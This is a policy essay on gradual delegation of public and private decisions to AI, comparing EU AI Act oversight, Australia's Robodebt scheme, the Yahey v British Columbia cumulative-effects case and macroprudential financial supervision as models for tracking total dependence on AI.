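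This number would be as rough a measure of delegation as New Zealand's count of 33 automated processes. The fields in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* cover the system's purpose, status and provider, and for public deployers a summary of the impact assessments. They do not include the number of decisions or the share the system makes. If the benefits agency had eight systems in 2031 and replaced four of them with one that did more work than the four together, its entries would fall from eight to five while the share of decisions it delegated rose.

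The database leaves out most private use. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that private deployers don't have to register. A recruitment product gets one entry from its provider, whether five employers use it or 50,000. Providers must also register systems in a high-risk area that they have judged not to be high-risk, for instance because the software only prepares a decision. These entries could help reveal functions that pass to AI through many small preparatory tools. But the 2026 amendments removed from these entries the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the product is available.

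Much other work falls outside the high-risk areas. Of the common types of AI agent that Nannini and colleagues review, one that ranks job applicants is high-risk. Agents that write and deploy code, answer customers or research a company's competitors usually face only transparency duties under the Act, though other laws may apply. A company could hand most of its office work to agents like these without producing any assessment under Article 27.

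The Act may still block some delegation. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet its requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Compliance costs will also deter some buyers. But most of these costs arise once per system, so a deployer that has already paid them saves money by giving the same system more decisions.

### General-purpose models and "loss of control"

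One general-purpose model can support work in hospitals, banks and ministries, so its provider may see more of the total handed over to AI than any single deployer. The Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's annotated *Article 55* defines this as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, rights or "society as a whole". Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

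A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives providers one way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers who follow it must always assess four risks, including loss of control. The Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines this as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That describes a model which escapes or resists its operators, but gradual loss of control can happen while every model follows its operators' instructions. In 2034 the benefits agency could still shut down all its models at any time, but it would then be unable to pay claims.

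Providers must also look for systemic risks beyond these four, and this part of the Code is more relevant to gradual disempowerment. Its examples include risks to democratic processes and risks from concentration of power. Under the Code, providers are to consider whether a risk grows with the model's reach and would be hard to reverse, how much human oversight there is, and how many businesses and individuals use the model. A recital adds that they should take "the extrapolation of current adoption rates" into account. A conscientious provider could assess gradual disempowerment on this basis.

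It would run into two difficulties. First, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, while a benefits office can hand over much of its work to fairly ordinary software. Second, the provider assesses risks that stem from its own model. Suppose the agency's twelve systems run on models from four companies, each of which handles about a quarter of the automated claims. Each company could correctly point out that the agency could switch to a competitor's model, even though the agency would depend almost entirely on the four models together.

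Under the Code, a provider that finds a model's systemic risks unacceptable must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model until they become acceptable. For the four named risks, the provider must define levels of concern based on what the model can do. For other risks, it may use different criteria if capability levels are unsuitable, so it could apparently set a criterion based on how dependent users have become. But a provider has little reason to volunteer a criterion that would restrict its own sales because its product was popular.

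The Commission's AI Office is better placed to combine information about different models. Providers that follow the Code send the Office a report on each model, including how people have used it and how the provider expects them to use it. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, few enough for the Office to compare their reports. In 2025 they warned that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to scan developments at the frontier of AI, and recommended creating a unit to do so.

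Under the 2026 amendments, the Office is to receive adequate resources and oversee many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can request information about these systems on its own initiative, but it can open an investigation only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Its new authority covers deployers only if they belong to the same business as the provider. A benefits agency that buys its software therefore remains under a national authority, and the reports on the models and the assessments of their use go to different offices.

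## Individual appeals against an automated scheme: Australia's Robodebt

There is much more evidence about individual appeals than about how overseers under the EU AI Act will perform in a benefits office, which is still unknown. Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used software to claim back welfare payments from people it believed had under-reported their wages. The scheme became known as Robodebt. Tribunal members were rejecting its method by March 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two and a half years.

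The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for these debts. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Robodebt's software matched tax records with welfare records and did some simple division, without using AI. The scheme is relevant to AI because the department treated the software's figure as a debt unless the person could disprove it.

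### How averaging produced false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that help arrives when income drops. But employers reported pay to the tax office as a total for the year, or for a period of employment within it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the average with the income that the recipient had declared for each one. If the average was higher, the department asked the recipient to show that they had not under-reported their income. If they did not, it demanded repayment.

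This example uses invented numbers and simplified benefit rules. A casual shop worker earns $1,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims no benefit. From January to June she has no work, truthfully declares no income and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight. Recipients can earn $100 a fortnight before their benefit falls, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. Her employer reports that she earned $13,000 over the tax year, which runs from July to June.

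| Period | Actual pay per fortnight | Averaged pay per fortnight | Benefit she received | Benefit due on averaged pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December (13 fortnights) | $1,000 | $500 | None | Not relevant |
| January to June (13 fortnights) | $0 | $500 | $600 | $400 |

The software calculates that she was overpaid $200 in each of 13 fortnights, or $2,600 in total, although she actually owes nothing. The department usually added a 10 per cent penalty, which brings the demand to $2,860.

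Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many recipients don't. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, an academic who analysed the scheme for a later public inquiry, explained that many work irregular hours and that students' working patterns follow the academic year, which does not coincide with the tax year.

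### The checks that the department removed

That inquiry was a Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department had matched tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt, but a discrepancy only prompted a review. Each year staff picked the roughly 20,000 files in which an overpayment seemed most likely. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay information.

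Robodebt dropped most of this work, because the predicted savings depended on involving as few staff as possible. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files it used to review in a year. Recipients had to find evidence about jobs they had held up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

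Many people never responded. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, and some letters went to old addresses. Others logged on and confirmed the correct annual total without any warning that the software would average it. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The department could therefore measure from its own figures how often an unchecked calculation settled the outcome, which is close to knowing the share of decisions it had delegated to the software. This did not lead the department to abandon averaging.

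The scheme did not even save much labour. The online system worked so badly that the department had to take on large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

### What the appeals achieved

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. Kyrou (2024), a judge who was then the tribunal's president, explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the tribunal's first tier held hearings in private, usually with only the applicant present, and did not publish its decisions.

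Only 450 people lodged first appeals with the tribunal between July 2016 and the end of March 2018, according to figures given to a Senate committee and reported by YourLifeChoices. That is fewer than one for every 200 people who already had averaged debts in January 2017. The tribunal decided 416 of these cases. It set aside 141 debts, varied 10 and left 265 unchanged.

Nearly two-thirds of the contested debts survived, which an official could have found somewhat reassuring. But in SBS's *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal*, Greens senator Rachel Siewert argued that the successful appeals should raise concerns about all the debts that nobody had appealed. The figures alone could not show which view was right, because they did not include the tribunal's reasons for setting debts aside.

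The tribunal's reasons were much more damaging, because some members held that averaged debts were unlawful, which would affect everyone with such a debt. Kyrou, citing the Royal Commission's count, reports that 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 questioned the legal basis for averaging, while about 114 accepted it in the circumstances of the case.

Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, made one of these rulings in March 2017. He asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department didn't attend, and in its written submissions it skipped two of the questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge the ruling, but the department continued to average other people's incomes.

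The department could have taken any of these cases to the tribunal's second tier, which usually published its decisions, but it never did. In May 2018 it was advised internally against a challenge because this would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department also didn't mention Carney's ruling to the tribunal in later cases, although its duties as a government litigant required it to. It justified its position by pointing out that some tribunal members still accepted averaging.

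Little of this reached the people in charge. A departmental secretary had a legal duty to take relevant tribunal decisions into account, but Kyrou notes that nobody told the secretary about the adverse ones. Elizabeth Bundy, the official who ran internal reviews, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

One appeal did prompt a wider review. In mid-2018 the Department of Human Services referred a ruling to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. The tribunal member had relied on an article by Carney, and the ruling and article together led officials to seek advice from a law firm. In August 2018 the firm delivered draft advice that the law did not permit averaging. Officials never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

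The department's lawyers could therefore see the problem from the appeals. But the tribunal could only correct the debt under appeal, and the department had an interest in keeping the rulings quiet.

### The Ombudsman's investigations

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates how federal agencies treat the public and can start an investigation without a complaint. In early 2017, after weeks of media reports about false debts, the Ombudsman began to examine Robodebt as a whole, including whether it was legal.

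In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department initially gave the Ombudsman only a newer opinion, which supported averaging. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials supplied the 2014 opinion but falsely claimed that the scheme had since changed to let recipients correct the tax data. This had always been part of the plan.

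In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported many technical problems but concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission records that the department had paused the online system in January and resumed it after this investigation. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that Robodebt was legal. The Ombudsman raised doubts again in 2018, but the department persuaded the office not to mention legality in its 2019 report.

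In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet. It referred neither official to prosecutors, because there was not enough admissible evidence.

The Ombudsman's investigation had a broader scope than any appeal, so its mistake did more harm than a tribunal member does by wrongly upholding one person's debt. The Ombudsman's conclusion helped the government defend every debt. Reviewers of a whole scheme need evidence that the agency cannot select for them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended a legal duty on agencies to assist the Ombudsman, stronger powers to obtain information, and a log of the Ombudsman's communications with agencies.

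### The test cases that ended averaging

Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish the applicant's debt. Instead of defending averaging in court, the department recalculated the debt from other evidence as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled. An agency can do this whenever it would rather give up one debt than face a public ruling.

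The case still led the government's lawyers to suggest asking for advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged income data could not establish a debt. On 19 November, shortly before that settlement became final, the responsible minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts from averaged income data alone.

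One person brought *Amato*, so individual cases can stop a scheme. Like Carney's ruling two years and eight months earlier, it dealt with the method behind all the debts. But *Amato* produced a public court declaration, and by then the government's senior lawyer had concluded that averaging was indefensible.

### The class action and the Royal Commission

On the day of the minister's announcement, recipients started a class action, in which a few applicants sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. The action came too late to stop averaging, but it helped people who had never appealed. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself. The government then promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. It also agreed to pay $112 million, including legal costs, in a settlement that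 the court approved in June 2021. About 394,000 people were due a share, compared with the 450 who had appealed by March 2018.

The settlement paid nothing to about 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class. They had been through the same stressful automated process as the others, but the government had assessed their debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they had provided. The Federal Court of Australia thought their claims would probably fail because this income information was accurate. The settlement compensated people for unlawful debts, so having been through the automated process was not enough to qualify.

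A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022. The commission could investigate the scheme's whole history, including what Cabinet knew, how lawyers gave advice and why appeals had so little effect. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses.

Those documents also revived the class action. In 2021 the court had seen little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission's material supported a new claim that officials had known this or recklessly disregarded it. In 2024 two class members sought to appeal against the first settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to a second one. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

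The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. The judge, Beach (2026), states in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the original $112 million. Up to $475 million of this is compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. People can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, depending on their category, or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement still excludes people who received a Robodebt notice but never had an averaged debt. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme started.

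### Reforms that make more use of appeals

Australia replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal's president must inform ministers of systemic problems that appear in its cases, and the tribunal must publish decisions with important legal or policy implications. It can also compel an agency to attend a hearing. A panel that includes a senior member can rule on significant issues, and most other members must consider its rulings in similar cases. Kyrou is confident that these and other changes would prevent another Robodebt, and thinks that with these powers the tribunal would have acted by March 2017.

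That is plausible for an unlawful scheme that people contest. But the president has to find systemic problems in the cases that reach the tribunal, and highly accurate software might lead to fewer cases even as it takes over more decisions, as the arithmetic of appeals under Article 22 showed.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also recommended considering a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body would not have to wait for appeals. The recommendation covers technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use, but not how many decisions agencies have automated or whether staff could resume making them. The Australian Government accepted all of the Commission's recommendations, fully or in principle.

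### How far group claims could reach

If Robodebt had been lawful and accurate, with Parliament authorising fully automated debt recovery, employers reporting each fortnight's pay and the software calculating every debt correctly, tribunal members would have upheld the debts. The Ombudsman would truthfully have reported that the scheme complied with the law, and a class action would have had no unlawfully collected money to recover. The department would still have stopped using the officers who used to check 20,000 files a year, and might eventually have lost the ability to do their work.

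Having to ask Parliament might have slowed this down. The Royal Commission thought that a law permitting Robodebt's averaging, which would have had to apply retrospectively, would certainly have met opposition. But parliaments can also agree, as New Zealand's did when it passed its automation law under urgency.

Group claims could achieve more than they did in Robodebt, and automation can make them easier to bring. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let a huge group of female employees sue together, largely because individual managers had made the disputed decisions at their own discretion. If one algorithm had made those decisions, the women would have had a shared practice to challenge. AI that treats each person differently could make group claims harder to bring, because a court might have to examine every conversation or recommendation separately.

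Courts might not have to identify each victim. Suppose an agency's biased AI refuses 2,500 claims when a fair system would have refused 2,000, but nobody can tell which 500 people were refused because of the bias. A court could calculate the loss to 500 people and divide the compensation among all 2,500. Courts have been reluctant to do this when a chemical has raised a whole group's risk of cancer, but legislators could allow it for AI.

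A group may even have a claim when no member has one alone. If a company unlawfully trains an AI model on 100,000 books, removing any single book might not affect the company's profits, but removing all of them would make the model unsellable. The authors could therefore show together, though not individually, that the company profited from their work. Delegating decisions to AI is similar in that each step may be harmless even when the total is not. Courts or legislators would probably have to adapt the law before such a group claim could succeed.

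In all these examples the defendant has broken a rule, by discriminating or by using books unlawfully. An agency breaks no rule by lawfully handing over one accurate process after another to AI. Legislators could create such a rule by limiting the share of claims that an agency may settle with AI and letting claimants sue as a group if the agency exceeds the limit. The claimants would not need to prove that the AI had treated any of them wrongly. But legislators would first have to choose the limit, and somebody would have to measure the share.

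Public inquiries and ombudsmen can investigate even when no rule has been broken. A government could ask a royal commission how much of a welfare agency's judgment has passed to AI and whether the agency could still work without it. Getting a government to ask is difficult. The Robodebt inquiry followed years of publicity about false debts, a defeat in court and a change of government, and it reported more than three and a half years after averaging ended. There would be much less pressure to investigate an agency that delegated its work without wronging anyone.

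## Permits judged one by one and their total effect: Yahey v British Columbia

The Robodebt class action depended on people who had lost money unlawfully. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha asks how the law should respond when AI damages society but nobody can prove a personal loss, and she looks to environmental law for a model.

Smuha distinguishes between individual, collective and societal harm. If police use biased facial recognition, a person it discriminates against suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of these harms across everyone the software treats this way. Societal harm is damage to an interest everyone shares, such as living in a society that treats its citizens equally. It affects even people whose faces the software never scans. In another of Smuha's examples, which is closer to a benefits office, officials who use AI to apply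 the law may not know enough to judge whether its output is justified. This makes them less accountable for their decisions, which weakens the rule of law even for people who never deal with them.

Lawsuits by individuals are a poor defence against societal harm. People may not know that AI has harmed them, their own loss may be too small to justify the cost of suing, or they may have consented in exchange for convenience. The damage also often builds up across many organisations, none of which feels responsible for the total.

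Smuha proposes three remedies:

- public oversight, including impact assessments that organisations publish and anyone can comment on
- an agency that monitors AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment
- rights to obtain information, take part in public decisions and challenge them in court, without having to show personal harm

The monitoring agency comes closest to overseeing the total handed over to AI. The impact assessments would mostly cover one AI system at a time, like those under Article 27 of the EU AI Act. Environmental regulators face the same problem when they review projects one at a time, and they address it with cumulative-effects assessment, which adds a project's effects to those of other past, present and likely future projects in the area.

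Smuha's definition of harm may not cover every gradual loss of control, because it requires that someone wrongfully set back an interest. If each delegation to AI is lawful and accurate, it is hard to say who has done wrong. One possible answer is that a government wrongs people by approving each step without ever examining their total effect. A Canadian judge reached a similar conclusion about land in Yahey v British Columbia.

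### A claim against the total

The Blueberry River First Nations live in northeastern British Columbia. In 1900 their ancestors joined Treaty 8, which protects their rights to hunt, fish and trap. The Crown's negotiators also promised not to forcibly interfere with their way of life. But the treaty let the government "take up" land for purposes such as settlement, mining and logging. Over the following century, the authorities approved thousands of wells, roads, pipelines, logging sites and other projects on this land.

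Blueberry sued the province in March 2015 (Blueberry River First Nations, 2025). The Supreme Court of British Columbia noted in *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021) that earlier cases about such rights had focused on single permits or specific legal provisions. Blueberry instead argued that all the permits together had breached the treaty.

The province framed the issue as whether it had taken up so much land that no meaningful rights remained. Justice Burke rejected this test, which would have let the province continue until there was almost nothing left to protect. It was enough for an infringement that development had significantly diminished Blueberry members' ability to hunt, fish and trap as part of their way of life. *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8* (Hamilton and Ettinger, 2021) emphasizes in its title that the infringement was gradual.

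### How the court measured disturbance

Blueberry's claim covered about four million hectares. An atlas based almost entirely on provincial data showed that by January 2016 industry and farming physically occupied 13 per cent of this area. But 73 per cent was within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance, and 84 per cent was within 500 metres.

Counting land within 250 metres of a disturbance helps explain the gap between 13 and 73 per cent. A road 10 metres wide covers one hectare per kilometre, but about 51 hectares lie on it or within 250 metres of it. The surrounding land matters because some animals avoid disturbed areas, and roads make it easier for predators and hunters to reach their prey.

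In a newer dataset, the figures were 85 and 91 per cent in September 2018. Some of the increase may reflect new development, but the dataset also included trails, recreation sites and communities that were not in the atlas.

The province objected that the data included pipelines and wells that companies had permission to build but had not built. It also argued that people could still hunt near many disturbances, such as logged areas. Its mapping expert, Ann Blyth, divided the territory into a grid and found oil and gas disturbances in 56 per cent of the squares. Blueberry's expert had used larger squares, each five kilometres across, and found disturbances in 91 per cent. Blyth agreed that both results were correct, since a larger square is more likely to contain at least one well or road.

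Justice Burke relied on the data partly because the province's own witnesses had called it the best available. The data also fit with declines in caribou and moose, and with Blueberry members' accounts of how hard it had become to hunt and trap. The judge's conclusions were fundamentally the same with either the 2016 or the 2018 figures. The court could therefore find the total too high even though the experts disagreed about its size.

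### Why the permits did not add up to a review

An oil or gas company had to buy tenure, the right to underground resources, from a ministry and then get permits for surface work from the Oil and Gas Commission. The ministry argued that tenure had no physical effect and therefore did not infringe treaty rights. But a witness from the commission understood tenure as a signal from government that an area was a candidate for development. Justice Burke found that each body believed the other was paying more attention to treaty rights and cumulative effects than it was, and that the result was "a gap through which Blueberry's rights have fallen".

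Companies also divided large projects into smaller applications. Blueberry might be asked about clearing land for a well without learning that a processing facility would follow, and officials would then consult it less thoroughly about the later stages. In 2012 Blueberry complained that the commission told it only about effects at specific sites. Officials repeatedly replied with standard letters that referred Blueberry to other bodies or insisted that they had dealt with its concerns.

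Nobody could easily work out the total, because different departments kept different records. Anyone counting the region's roads would have had to search several datasets, without knowing whether they had found them all or counted some roads twice. Consultants needed about a year to combine the records. The EU AI Act could create a similar problem, since reports on AI models and assessments of their use go to different offices.

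The province did have a policy on cumulative effects, the Cumulative Effects Framework, under which officials were to assess the condition of forests, aquatic ecosystems, grizzly bears and moose. The first assessments were scheduled for 2015, but by the summer of 2020 the province had completed only the one on grizzly bears. The policy also set no thresholds, and the commission's chief executive told staff in 2017 that it created no new legal requirements, so even a complete set of assessments would not have limited the total effect.

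The court declared that the province had breached the treaty and could no longer authorise activities that breached it. It suspended the second declaration for six months and told both sides to negotiate "timely enforceable mechanisms" to assess and manage cumulative effects. The province's attorney general announced that it would not appeal (Government of British Columbia, 2021).

### An annual cap

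The agreement that followed in January 2023 capped new disturbance from oil and gas at 750 hectares a year. It also protected more than 650,000 hectares from resource development, according to BOE Report (2023), an industry news site. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, stressed that the cap applied to land and not to production. Companies can still extract as much as they like from land they have already disturbed. The agreement also set up a C$200 million fund to restore land, according to the law firm Fasken (2023).

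The Oil and Gas Commission's successor, the BC Energy Regulator, administers the cap. Its *BRFN Implementation Agreement Technical Workshop* slides describe the limit as about half the level of disturbance in earlier years. They divide the 750 hectares among three zones, with 200 in each of two zones and 350 in the rest of the territory. The regulator counts a disturbance when it issues the permit, not when construction begins. Under the proposed allocation rules, half of each zone's allowance would go to the larger tenure holders in proportion to their holdings. The regulator would distribute the other half at its discretion, partly according to how well companies had minimised cumulative effects.

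The Government of British Columbia's *Treaty 8 Planning and Mitigation Regulation* (2023) makes the cap binding by forbidding the regulator to authorise new disturbance above it. Suppose the regulator has already issued permits for 195 of the 200 hectares in one zone, and another company applies for 10. The regulator cannot permit all 10, even if the project would do little damage by itself. Reviewing each application separately would not provide this power, because the answer depends on how much the regulator has already approved.

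The cap slows the total's growth but doesn't stop it. Industry and farming already occupied about half a million hectares in 2016, and 750 hectares is roughly 0.02 per cent of the territory. Reducing the total depends on restoration, which is slow. A draft provincial plan on caribou estimated that cleared lines take more than 35 years to recover on higher ground and at least 100 years in lowlands. In July 2026 Blueberry unveiled an orchard of native plants that could help restore thousands of industrial sites, according to The Canadian Press (2026).

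### Disputes over exemptions

In May 2024 the province announced a plan for the Gundy area, which covers nearly 53,000 hectares (Government of British Columbia, 2024). An amendment that July exempted this area from the caps, along with a second area covered by a plan with the Halfway River First Nation. It also lowered the annual limit for the remaining territory to 732 hectares, starting in 2025.

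Blueberry went back to court in July 2024, as Duncanson, Sutherland and colleagues (2024) report in *Blueberry River First Nations files claim against B.C. for the Gundy Plan*. It alleged that the province had privately agreed the Gundy Plan with Blueberry's chief, without the elected council's knowledge. According to the claim, the province wanted to allow 680 hectares of disturbance in the Gundy area over five years. Blueberry River First Nations' *Purported approval of land use plan under 2023 Implementation Agreement disputed* explains that Blueberry had originally wanted to protect the whole area, but had agreed to let companies develop 40 per cent of it on conditions that included the caps. The exemption was still in the regulation in December 2025.

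Two other First Nations that share the treaty territory, Halfway River and Doig River, sued the province in 2023. Duncanson and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Osler, attribute these lawsuits to the greater decision-making power that the agreement gives Blueberry. They also doubt that a community of roughly 550 people can help write all the land-use plans the agreement requires. The numerical cap has therefore not ended the conflict, much of which is now about who may grant exemptions and who speaks for the people the cap protects.

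Even after *Yahey*, cumulative effects alone do not always give grounds to challenge a permit in Canada. In June 2026 Alberta's Court of Appeal dismissed a case from Fort McMurray 468 First Nation, which wanted to contest approvals for an oilfield waste facility. *No Standing Without Specifics* (2026), by the law firm Bennett Jones, concludes that evidence of cumulative effects cannot replace evidence that the project itself would cause direct harm.

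### The opposite direction in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before they approve them. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an agency must consider pending proposals together if they will have a cumulative effect on a region. Broader regulations from 1978 required agencies to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions. Under them, individually minor actions could be significant together.

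The first Trump administration removed this requirement in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In 2025 the second Trump administration withdrew the regulations altogether. Even at its strictest, the requirement was only to study cumulative effects, and an agency that had done so properly could still approve the project.

The Supreme Court narrowed what courts can demand of these studies in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved the railway after producing an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court ruled that the study did not sufficiently examine the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil elsewhere.

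All eight justices who took part sided with the railway's supporters. The five-justice majority held that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about the scope of its study. It also held that the Board did not have to assess the effects of drilling and refining projects that were separate from the railway in time or place, especially because it had no authority over them.

There is a good practical argument for limiting each review to its own project. If every permit requires a study of everything connected to it, the studies become very long and opponents can always find something missing. The same could happen if each benefits office had to predict AI's effect on the whole state before it bought one piece of software. But if every agency examines only its own project, somebody else has to examine the total, and British Columbia's two approval bodies show that nobody may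 do so when each relies on the other. This is an argument for having a separate reviewer examine the total and making its findings binding on the agencies that issue permits.

The American and Canadian judgments do not directly contradict each other. The railway's opponents relied on a law about procedure, while Blueberry had treaty rights protected by Canada's constitution.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

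Land is easier to measure than delegation. A hectare of road and a hectare of pipeline add up to two hectares, but there is no agreed way to add 1,000 benefit decisions to one draft law. Government inventories and economy-wide surveys of AI use could serve as measures, but neither is as widely accepted as hectares. The court's figures also depended on choices about distance and grid size, and measures of delegation would depend on similar ones. A survey that counted every office using any AI would give a much higher figure than one that counted the decisions AI settled, just as larger grid squares gave a higher figure for disturbance.

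Blueberry also had a baseline, the way of life the treaty promised to protect. A welfare agency could compare its current staff and workload with those of an earlier year, but it would have to justify its choice of year. Many agencies used rule-based software long before they adopted modern AI, and no law guarantees that people will keep making a particular share of decisions.

The lack of such a promise is probably the biggest legal difference. Smuha's proposals would let people go to court without proving personal harm, but judges would still need a duty to enforce. Legislators could require an agency to assess how much it has already delegated before it delegates more. They could do this without first setting a numerical limit. The court in *Yahey* did not set one either, and the 750-hectare figure came from negotiations.

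Oil and gas development and delegation to AI both bring benefits but distribute them differently. A provincial official testified that oil and gas brought the province between C$100 million and C$175 million in a typical year, which helped pay for services such as health care and education. Blueberry received just over C$18 million from its agreements with the province between 2006 and 2013, while its members bore much of the damage to hunting and trapping. With AI, the people who benefit may also be the ones who lose control. A claimant who is paid sooner, and in the right amount, has little reason to sue over the agency's growing dependence on software. One objection to limiting delegation is that a cap might deny that claimant a better service.

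Copying the cap's design for AI would create another problem. British Columbia doesn't count a new well on an existing site, which makes sense because the well disturbs little additional land. A similar rule for AI would count new systems but ignore additional decisions handed to existing ones. A benefits agency could then go from automating a tenth of its claims to nearly all of them without using any of its allowance.

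## Supervising banks one by one and the financial system as a whole

Unlike British Columbia's permit system, financial regulation has a separate reviewer for the system as a whole. Microprudential supervision checks whether each bank or insurer is sound. Macroprudential supervision checks whether many of them could get into trouble together and stop lending or making payments. In the UK, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is responsible for macroprudential supervision. The Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), which sets out the committee's views on AI, explains that firms' collective behaviour can threaten the system even where supervisors manage the risks at each firm well.

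### Why checking each bank is not enough

A standard example is a bank that sells assets after a loss. In this version, which uses invented numbers, ten identical banks each own £100 billion of assets and owe £90 billion. The £10 billion difference is each bank's capital, which absorbs losses. Supervisors want capital to be at least 8 per cent of assets. Each bank then loses £3 billion, leaving it with £7 billion of capital and £97 billion of assets, a ratio of 7.2 per cent.

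One bank can repair its ratio by selling £9.5 billion of assets to repay debt, since £7 billion is 8 per cent of the remaining £87.5 billion. A supervisor who considers only that bank should approve. But if all ten banks sell at once, they may drive prices down. If prices fall by 2 per cent, each bank loses another £1.9 billion and ends up with a ratio of 5.9 per cent, lower than before the sale.

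The UK and many other countries created macroprudential authorities after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Individual banks can't easily prevent this kind of problem. A bank selling assets doesn't know whether nine others are about to do the same, and would have little reason to hold back even if it knew. The Bank of England calls firms "outcome agnostic" when they lack the information or incentives to consider their effect on the system.

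AI could cause similar problems in lending and trading. If many banks use models with the same weakness, they may all underestimate the same risk and lend too cheaply, or all turn away the same customers. Traders whose AI follows similar strategies may hold similar investments and sell them at the same time.

If one bank's model wrongly rejects a self-employed person, they can apply elsewhere, but if most banks use that model, most will reject them. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this shared reliance on one model "algorithmic monoculture".

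### How DORA combines firms' records

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and aims to keep financial firms running when their technology fails. It covers firms including banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto-asset companies. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, any outside company that supplies these firms with services such as cloud computing, software or data analytics counts as a third-party provider. These services can include AI, though DORA is not specifically about AI.

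Every financial firm must keep a register of its contracts for such services and identify those that support critical or important functions. The register helps the firm and its supervisor review the firm's outsourcing. Because all firms use the same templates, supervisors can also combine the registers to see which suppliers the whole sector depends on. The scattered records in *Yahey* were much harder to combine.

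Three European authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes collecting the registers as the first step. The authorities then assess the suppliers against four criteria in DORA:

- how a large-scale failure of the supplier would affect financial services
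- how important the firms that rely on it are to the financial system
- how far firms rely on it for critical or important functions
- how difficult it would be to replace

A single bank's register can show that the bank would struggle to replace its cloud provider, but not how many other banks would need a replacement on the same day.

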